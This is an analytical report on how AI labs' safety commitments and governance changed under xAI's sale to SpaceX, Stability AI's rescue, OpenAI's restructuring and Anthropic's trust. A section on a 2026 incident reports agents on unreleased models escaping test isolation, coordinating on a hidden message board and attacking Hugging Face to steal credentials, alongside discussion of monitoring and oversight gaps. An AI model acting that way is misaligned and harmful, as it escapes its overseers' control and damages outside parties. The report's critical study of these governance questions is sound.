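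The June rewrite went much further. It dropped the citation of the California law, both numerical thresholds, and any mention of working with the four outside bodies that had helped xAI identify dangerous steps: SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; NIST, the US standards agency; RAND, a research organization; and EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists. It still refers to NIST's published standards on risk management and information security.

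Losing the biology threshold matters more, because it limited how often Grok could answer dangerous questions. The honesty threshold allowed a model to lie in almost half of the test's cases, and xAI reported that several versions of Grok lied only slightly less often than that.

xAI also made real improvements in June. It added manipulation as a fourth main risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its security plan now covers state-sponsored attackers and insiders, where it had earlier promised only to stop a motivated thief with no government behind him. In 2025 the company had relied on Grok's basic refusals to prevent hacking, on the grounds that its models were weaker than human professionals. By June it accepted that such models could already help attackers, and it added training, filters and monitoring.

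Most importantly, xAI now promises not to continue developing, releasing or using a model unless it finds the risks acceptable. The 2025 texts let it release a model that did badly on a particular benchmark if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, but the June rules on accepting risk contain no such exception. The new promise is stronger on paper, but without published numbers, outsiders can't tell when xAI has broken it.

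European rules probably explain much of the rewrite. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, months before the sale, and the June text uses the code's vocabulary throughout. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying law on 2 August 2026. The code lets companies give regulators a full framework and publish only a summary, so the missing thresholds may still exist in an unpublished document, though xAI has not said so.

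The safety commitments still come from xAI alone. The June framework names xAI LLC as the company responsible for Grok, but xAI's parent, SpaceX, now announces new models, pays for the computing power and decides how many people work on safety. Even if xAI intends to honor every clause, it may have to ask SpaceX for the staff to do so.

### Staff, scandals and warnings to investors

xAI had "two or three" people working on safety in January 2026, according to Washington Post reporting cited in a letter that safety groups sent to prospective SpaceX investors that May. The company had just spent $5.1 billion on a year's research. Whatever kept the safety team so small, it can't have been the cost of a few more salaries.

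In February 2026, one former employee told The Verge that safety was a dead organization at xAI, and another said Musk was trying to make Grok more "unhinged" because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job and that Tesla and SpaceX had no separate safety departments either. That approach works less well for xAI, whose own framework assigns particular risks to particular people, than it may for cars and rockets, which engineers can test against known physical limits and regulators also inspect.

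The worst public failure came just before the sale, in late December 2025 and early January 2026, when X users had Grok produce thousands of sexualized images of women and children. Reporters who emailed xAI received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. At least 37 US attorneys general wrote to the company demanding that it protect women and children.

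Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who became one of its leaders, says the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to its leadership. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he claims he had complained repeatedly about Grok's lack of safeguards (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). He blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, for ignoring instructions from Musk, who he says expected proper safety testing. No court has ruled on the claims, and neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately answered requests for comment.

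These are one side's allegations, but the timing of events matters more here than who was right. Kim's firing, the image scandal and the count of two or three safety staff all came before the sale.

SpaceX had to disclose these problems in the prospectus for its stock offering. It warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried a greater risk of explicit, exploitative or nonconsensual content. It also disclosed investigations and lawsuits over sexualized images, an Irish inquiry into Grok's handling of personal data, and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children. By December 2025 it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of the image complaints (*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*).

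SpaceX discussed these mainly as risks to its own business. It listed California's and New York's AI safety laws among the rules that could raise its costs or make it restrict the less constrained modes. Still, investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives a company a reason to be candid that it lacks when writing a voluntary framework. Joining a listed company led to more disclosure of xAI's safety failures than its own policies had.

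The May letter came from several nonprofits, including Guidelight AI Standards, which two former OpenAI employees had founded. They asked SpaceX to say whether xAI would keep building frontier models after the Anthropic deal and, if so, to publish a safety and governance plan. They also acknowledged progress, including a wider agreement with the White House to allow tests of xAI's models before release. WIRED, which reported the letter, got no immediate response from either company.

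A second letter came from SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union pension funds, which wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 16 June, after the shares had begun trading. SOC complained that SpaceX had not told investors about the co-founders' departures or Musk's remark about rebuilding (Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026)). SpaceX had warned in general terms about staff turnover. SOC, which owned no SpaceX stock, was concerned about the value of xAI's assets, but the departures also matter for safety because the people who wrote and ran the lab's early policies may have been among those who left.

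In September 2026, SpaceX said that Grok 4.7 had set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests, one in biology and one in hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). These results are welcome and cover two of the dangers in the framework. But a company that picks its tests and reports the good scores afterwards has not committed itself to anything, whereas the 2025 thresholds, though weak, set a pass mark in advance.

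### How much the sale explains

Most of the evidence suggests that xAI's safety practices were weak long before SpaceX bought it. The first version of its framework, *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* from February 2025, covered only models that were not yet in development. Most of its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X%" followed by an example. xAI promised an updated version within three months but took six.

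Some of the wording also got weaker in those six months. In the draft, xAI said it would immediately notify law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm. By August, it said only that it might do so if it thought this was warranted. xAI also dropped the draft's statement that safeguards were adequate only if Grok stayed within the stated thresholds. xAI had bought X between the two versions, but nothing links the deal to the changes. A simpler explanation is that lawyers edited the draft into a policy the company might have to follow.

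The sale also changed less than most acquisitions do. SpaceX's accounts treat xAI, X and SpaceX as companies under common control, because Musk controlled all three before the mergers. Lawyers would not call this a change of control in the usual sense. DeepMind's new owner could overrule its founders, but Musk had the final say at xAI both before and after the sale. xAI is therefore a poor test of how a new owner affects a lab's promises, and a better example of what happens when one person's companies support each other financially.

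New laws make the comparison even harder. California's law took effect one month before the deal, and European enforcement was approaching when xAI rewrote the framework in June. Either could have led xAI to change the text under any owner.

The sale may still have mattered in two ways. Most of the remaining co-founders left within two months, although several others had gone earlier, and some may have stayed only until the deal made their shares easier to sell. The sale also moved decisions about money and staff to a parent that has published no AI safety framework. Blaming the sale for more would require evidence that xAI's safety work got worse after February 2026. The public record shows a vaguer framework, but also better cyber safeguards and more government testing.

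### Stability AI: a smaller lab and a real cash crisis

Stability AI is a clearer case of distress. The company became famous in August 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. Two months later it raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. It then spent far more on computing than it earned.

By early 2024 Stability AI had almost run out of money. The Information reported that Stability had lost more than $30 million in the first quarter on less than $5 million of revenue, and owed nearly $100 million to cloud providers and others. Emad Mostaque, its founder and chief executive, resigned in March after months of pressure from investors. In April the company cut about a tenth of its staff.

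A group of investors that included Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, rescued Stability AI in June. They put in about $80 million and installed Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive. According to press reports, suppliers forgave about $100 million of the company's debt and released it from about $300 million of future commitments. Stability could not have carried on as before without this deal. xAI never needed such concessions from its creditors.

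Stability had already lost its most important researchers. Robin Rombach and several colleagues who had developed Stable Diffusion left around the time of Mostaque's resignation and founded Black Forest Labs. In August 2024 they released an image model called Flux, which xAI built into Grok. Within days, X users were making fake pictures of politicians that other image generators would have refused to produce. Stability had signed the White House commitments and an industry agreement against deceptive AI in elections, but its former researchers were free to supply their new model to a company with looser rules.

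The crisis also affected the release of Stable Diffusion 3. Stability announced the model in February 2024 and released a smaller version for download on 12 June, less than two weeks before the rescue. Users complained that it produced mangled human bodies, which many blamed on heavy filtering of nudity from the training data, and that its license restricted commercial use. In July, under its new management, Stability admitted that the model had fallen short and made it free for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue. A better version, Stable Diffusion 3.5, followed in October. If the filtering was to blame, Stability had kept a safety measure during its crisis even though it made the product worse, but the company was also short of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

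Stability had fewer safety promises to lose than xAI. It never published a framework on extreme risks, and it did not sign the Seoul commitments, which other companies were joining in May 2024 while Stability looked for a buyer. Its main promises concerned misuse of images. In April 2024, a month after Mostaque left, Stability and other AI companies adopted child safety principles organized by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which included keeping child abuse material out of training data. Stanford researchers had found such material a few months earlier in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of image links used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

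The new owners did not abandon these promises, and from 31 July 2025 Stability went further by banning the use of its models to make sexually explicit content. By then it was selling mainly to film, music and advertising companies. The advertising group WPP had invested, and the film director James Cameron had joined the board. Customers like these do not want their supplier associated with pornography, so the ban also served Stability's commercial interest. At xAI, which sold "Spicy" mode to subscribers, commercial interest conflicted with safety policy. A rescued lab's customers may therefore affect its safety commitments as much as its new owners do.

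But the new rules could do little about the old models. Millions of people had already downloaded the 2022 versions and shared altered copies without the original safety filter. The license forbade some harmful uses, but neither Stability nor its new owners can see what people do with the models on their own computers.

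## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions attached to it

OpenAI rebuilt its legal structure in 2019 and again in 2025 because it wanted more capital than investors would put into the structure it had. Unlike Stability AI, it has never run out of money, and no other company has bought it. The 2025 change is unusually well documented because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI accept written conditions before the change went ahead.

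### From a charity to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave only about $130 million over the next several years, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore created a capped-profit company, saying it would need to spend billions on computing power and staff. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Most of the work moved to the company, and the nonprofit's annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited by WTOP, a Washington news station.

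On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board gave no financial reason. OpenAI was growing fast, and its employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return, Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

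A law firm's review later attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. So investors did not overrule a safety decision. But the board had all the formal power it needed to dismiss him and still had to reverse its decision, because the staff could leave for Microsoft, a richer company. Microsoft hired Inflection's team with a similar offer four months after the dismissal.

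In its next fundraising round, in October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In December OpenAI announced a plan to remove the nonprofit's control, saying that investors willing to provide so much capital wanted ordinary shares. In March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading a $40 billion round, reserved the right to cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

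Investors were competing to fund OpenAI, so it was not in financial distress, but it had accepted money on terms that set a deadline for changing its governance. It completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025 at a valuation of about $500 billion, and its valuation had reached $852 billion by June 2026.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

The law requires a charity to use its assets for its charitable purpose. A charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors sold those assets too cheaply, and its beneficiaries are often too scattered to act. State attorneys general therefore represent the beneficiaries, as they have long done when nonprofit hospitals became for-profit businesses. In OpenAI's case the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney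 general also had authority, because he supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review of OpenAI's restructuring on 9 October 2024, after news reports about it and more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Her office wanted the safety mission to take priority over profit, and the nonprofit to keep control and receive a fair share of the money and access to the technology. California Attorney General Rob Bonta worked with her, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

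OpenAI planned the restructuring because it needed capital, and that need also gave the attorneys general strong leverage over the terms. Either could have asked a court to block the deal, and even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won might have run past its investors' deadline.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The main document is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office signed with OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. The most important terms for safety are these:

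- **Control.** The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint directors of the new public benefit corporation (PBC) and a power to remove them.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' profits.
- **Halting releases.** The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.
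- **Sales.** The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell the company or its material assets, to change its mission, or to create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.
- **Notice.** The nonprofit must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or a weakening of its Class N rights.
- **Resources and reporting.** The PBC must lend the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, and must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

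These terms are stronger than anything DeepMind's founders got from Google. They are written and public, and the other party is a state government, which OpenAI can't hire or buy out. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes over it.

The arrangement also has gaps. The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a sale but no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop one. (The 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts, and the nonprofit pays for any experts he hires.) The nonprofit's board has the power to approve a sale and may also give up the nonprofit's Class N shares. Almost all of the board's members also sit on the PBC's board.

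A license-and-hire deal might avoid these terms. If a large company hired most of OpenAI's researchers and took a non-exclusive license to its models, OpenAI would still own its assets and the nonprofit would still appoint the directors. The attorney general could argue that the directors had failed in their duty to the charity, but the clauses on sales and changes of control might not apply. Microsoft's offer in November 2023 shows that the danger is realistic.

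Only the attorneys general can enforce the conditions. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The ruling did not decide whether the restructuring had wronged the charity.

### What the nonprofit lost

The restructuring was better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan would have been, but worse in most respects than the arrangement it replaced. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, compares all three in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

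| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission outranks profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the company | None beyond a minority stake | Appoints directors; approves safety decisions |
| Profits above the cap | Went to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's own stake | About 2%, by 2023 reports | Roughly 9% to 19%, by press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
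| Control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond safety approvals |
| Charter's promise to stop competing | In force | Not mentioned | Kept, but not in the company's legal charter |

Whether the nonprofit came out ahead financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI grows into a large but ordinary technology company, a 26% stake is worth far more than the old 2% plus a claim on profits above a cap that might never be reached. The cap was meant for a case in which AI makes its owners so rich that society needs a claim on the surplus. An early investor who put in $10 million could have taken out at most $1 billion, and everything beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit. Now the investor's return has no limit. OpenAI has not published its later caps or the full terms of the nonprofit's right to more shares, so outsiders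 can't calculate how successful the company would have to be for the new arrangement to leave the nonprofit worse off.

The nonprofit's right to more shares takes effect only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee, since the nonprofit now gains from speed in decisions where the public may need caution.

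The nonprofit's loss of control over AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, was less visible. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's license, so in principle the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI.

### The promise to stop competing

The assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead, which is an unusual promise for a company. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI's leaders made the promise because they feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions.

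Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. Such claims rarely require a company to do anything specific, but OpenAI's might require it to give up its business.

Under the memorandum, the PBC must publish the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware attorney general's office regarded this as one of the main concessions it had won. But the Charter's promise to assist a rival that is closer to building AGI is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company directly, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. Not For Private Gain (2026) found the text still online but little public sign of how OpenAI now regards it. Altman said in 2026 that he expected to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he meant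 it, OpenAI should already be able to explain how it would judge a rival's claim to be closer.

### The first year of compliance

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that any frontier lab's board has slowed a release. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, why, or when. The committee existed before the recapitalization, so the delays may have happened under the old structure.

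The two boards still overlap heavily. For most of the year Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second such director. Christiano led work at OpenAI on aligning language models with human intentions and later worked on AI safety for the US government.

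The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven nonprofit directors still have duties to both companies. The count is correct, but the appointment matters more than the review suggests because it gives Kolter a colleague with no duty to shareholders and the technical knowledge to question what OpenAI's staff tell the board. The two of them can't outvote the other nine, but they can object and record their reasons, which the attorneys general can ask to see.

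The directors must also take yearly training on their separate duties. The PBC's own compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers.

Some of OpenAI's directors and executives also have financial ties to companies that do business with it. The *Report Card* cites evidence from the Musk trial that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. It puts Altman's stakes in such companies at more than $2 billion. Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This doesn't prove that any director put money ahead of safety. But the memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, and the board itself decides who is independent.

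The nonprofit also seems to have no staff to oversee the PBC. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they work mainly on grants and general operations. By September it had not appointed a chief executive. When lawyers at the Musk trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, he said that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organization. The safety research does happen at the PBC, but a committee of part-time directors without its own analysts has to rely on the people it is supposed to check.

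OpenAI also appears not to have published its first annual report on the mission. Not For Private Gain had found none by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than 13 months after the recapitalization. OpenAI might argue that a yearly report need not arrive exactly on the anniversary. This document matters more than most corporate reports because it could reveal how often the committee has acted, what staff it has, and what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right.

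Some critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the latest version omits the word "safely". That change was to the summary in the nonprofit's tax filings, whereas the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware announcement summarizes that mission as including "safe development and distribution" of the technology. The wording that a court would enforce has therefore not changed, though the edit does little to help OpenAI's credibility.

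### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

The hardest test of the conditions came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of unreleased models. Agents running on those models broke out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, which Not For Private Gain uses to reconstruct what the staff knew and when.

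The agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed the board but did not understand its significance. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public.

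Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of the earlier warnings. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it included the tests. But its best-defined power is to stop a release, and this harm came from unreleased models. The committee could not have halted the tests unless someone told it there was a problem.

Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. A violation is hard to establish, because the rule applies to directors, and engineers and incident responders made the known decisions in June and July. An engineer who lets a test continue to avoid delay has not broken any term of the memorandum. The stronger complaint is that the committee had no staff of its own to read incident reports. With a few such people, it might have learned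 of the message board in May.

OpenAI replied in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. It also admitted that it had not been monitoring every test and training run in which models used tools. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, and staff must pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

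These measures are expensive for a company that loses money and competes for capital, so they are evidence that the need for money does not always determine what a company does. OpenAI presented them as its own decision and did not mention the committee, although it has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August.

In November OpenAI let four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessing its models and safeguards from within the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's rules for them on publication and conflicts of interest. On the same day, the Los Angeles Times reported, California, which had negotiated the memorandum, sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

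### Two safety frameworks

OpenAI now has two published safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
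| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Models at the highest danger level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt; no release until OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents | Covers some cases, where a model might evade oversight |
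| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI may seek it |
| Legal penalty for a breach | None specific to the framework | Fines under California law |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. This is accurate for the provisions on halting development and on models kept inside the company, the two most relevant to the Hugging Face attack. It is less accurate elsewhere, because the newer framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and the older one already left outside testing largely to OpenAI's judgment.

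Critics suspect that OpenAI will drop whatever the law does not require. When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework, it responded that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Both can be true, because California can fine a company for breaking its legal framework, so a cautious lawyer will include only what the company is sure to do. The more ambitious promises then stay in a voluntary document that the company can change by itself. xAI's rewrite a month later also moved toward the legal minimum, but xAI had no stronger second document to fall back on.

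Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, advises on whether safeguards are good enough, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides. He appoints the group's members and can act without them. The board may reverse his decision. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

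On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But the framework contained no such standard, because OpenAI had expected to add one before any model reached that level.

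OpenAI paused many of Astra's workloads and let others continue under its new security rules. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI can reply that it specified them in the August post and that the framework does not say which document they must appear in. OpenAI probably has the better case under the literal rule. But a threshold is supposed to commit a lab before it knows how much a model is worth, and OpenAI wrote its standard when Astra was already in training. It promised to revise the framework, and in mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

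### Who does the safety work

The staff behind these frameworks have changed repeatedly. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team less than a year after creating it and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its research. It later closed two smaller groups, AGI Readiness in 2024 and Mission Alignment in 2026.

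The preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, may have been the fourth that OpenAI disbanded. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides may be describing the same reorganization, since a company can move people into other groups and keep a team's name and function. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

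A good argument for merging safety into research is that researchers who train a model can fix a problem that a separate team could only report, and after the attack OpenAI said it was applying its alignment methods at more stages of training. The drawback of merging is that nobody's job depends on finding reasons to stop. A separate team also has a headcount and a leader, so outsiders can notice when it shrinks. Once its members are scattered among research groups, the company can reduce their safety work without announcing it.

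The memorandum's effectiveness depends most on who prepares the evidence that reaches the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges a model from written reports on its abilities and safeguards. If the people who write those reports now work for the managers who want to release the model, the committee's power to halt the release is weaker in practice, even though the memorandum's terms haven't changed. The memorandum protects the committee's authority and its chair's access to information, but it does not require OpenAI to keep any particular safety team.

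These reorganizations began well before the recapitalization and continued after it, while OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold, so a shortage of cash does not explain them. They more likely resulted from competition, a growing product business, and a genuine belief that separate teams had not worked.

### What a stock offering would leave

OpenAI may soon have many more owners, because on 8 June 2026 it said it had filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a stock offering. It had not decided on timing and said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. O'Brien quotes an analyst who saw few other sources for the capital OpenAI needs. By September, press reports pointed to an offering in 2027 or sooner. Because the filing is confidential, the public has not seen the share structure OpenAI proposes.

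A public offering would not automatically end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would still appoint the PBC's directors through its Class N shares, and the rule on safety decisions would remain in the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI would need the nonprofit's written approval to sell the public a new class of shares with votes on directors, and would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before weakening the Class N rights.

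The other shareholders already have some power, however. By a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any 12 months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the recapitalization, so it would need allies with a little over 7% to block a removal, and more if an offering diluted its stake. The PBC's board currently has nine members, so investors could remove three a year. The nonprofit would choose the replacements, so shareholders could not install their own candidates, but a director who wanted to keep the seat would have reason to avoid angering large funds.

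A listing would also change the consequences of the committee delaying a model. Today, the public might never hear of a delay, as with Kolter's two requests. At a listed company, delaying a flagship product could move the share price the same afternoon, and some shareholders might sue over how the company had disclosed the delay. The directors would still have to ignore the price when deciding, while knowing that everyone was watching it.

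A public offering would also improve disclosure. SpaceX's prospectus revealed more about xAI's safety problems than xAI's own policies had, and OpenAI would probably have to describe the nonprofit's powers and the committee's contract as risks to investors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that those powers and the contract will survive an offering. It also wants to know whose shares OpenAI would use if it carried out its own proposal for AI companies to give the US government a 5% stake, since taking them from the nonprofit would reduce the nonprofit's vote.

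The greatest risk comes from the nonprofit's own right to give up control. If OpenAI urgently needed money, investors could make a simpler share structure a condition of their support, as they did in 2024. The nonprofit's board would then have to choose between keeping its Class N shares and protecting the value of its stake, which is worth nearly $200 billion and funds all its charitable work. Directors could justify giving up the shares on the grounds that protecting the stake also served the mission, and the attorneys general would have 21 days to decide whether to challenge the decision in court.

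## Anthropic: raising capital without being sold

Anthropic has never had a new owner or a cash crisis, but in February 2026 it withdrew its best-known safety promise. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that three months later the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, days before it confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock offering. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It expected to net about $117 billion from this offering and a private sale to seven technology companies.

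Anthropic began as a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it didn't have to convert from a charity or satisfy an attorney general. Its main safeguard is a trust that the company designed for itself.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is meant to choose directors who will take the company's public mission seriously. Its trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They hold one share of Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic created the class in 2023, at the close of a funding round. It explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the number of seats the trust fills would grow with time and with the money the company raised. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust gained the right to elect a majority, four of seven directors, in February 2026.

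But the trust has rarely had four directors on the board. It filled its fourth seat in April by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. The trust's directors were therefore a majority for only about five weeks, and then held three of six occupied seats while Anthropic prepared its offering. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force at the time. So Dario Amodei, who is both chief executive and a director, would normally have decided any disagreement between the trust's three directors and the other three.

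Four of the five trustee positions were also filled in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees are experienced in running and advising institutions, but none has worked mainly on AI safety. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus.

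The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

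### Who can overrule the trust

The founders and employees have some power over the trust. When the trustees elect one designated director, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects the committee's members to be independent directors, but Anthropic uses an exemption for companies whose board has a controlling shareholder, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

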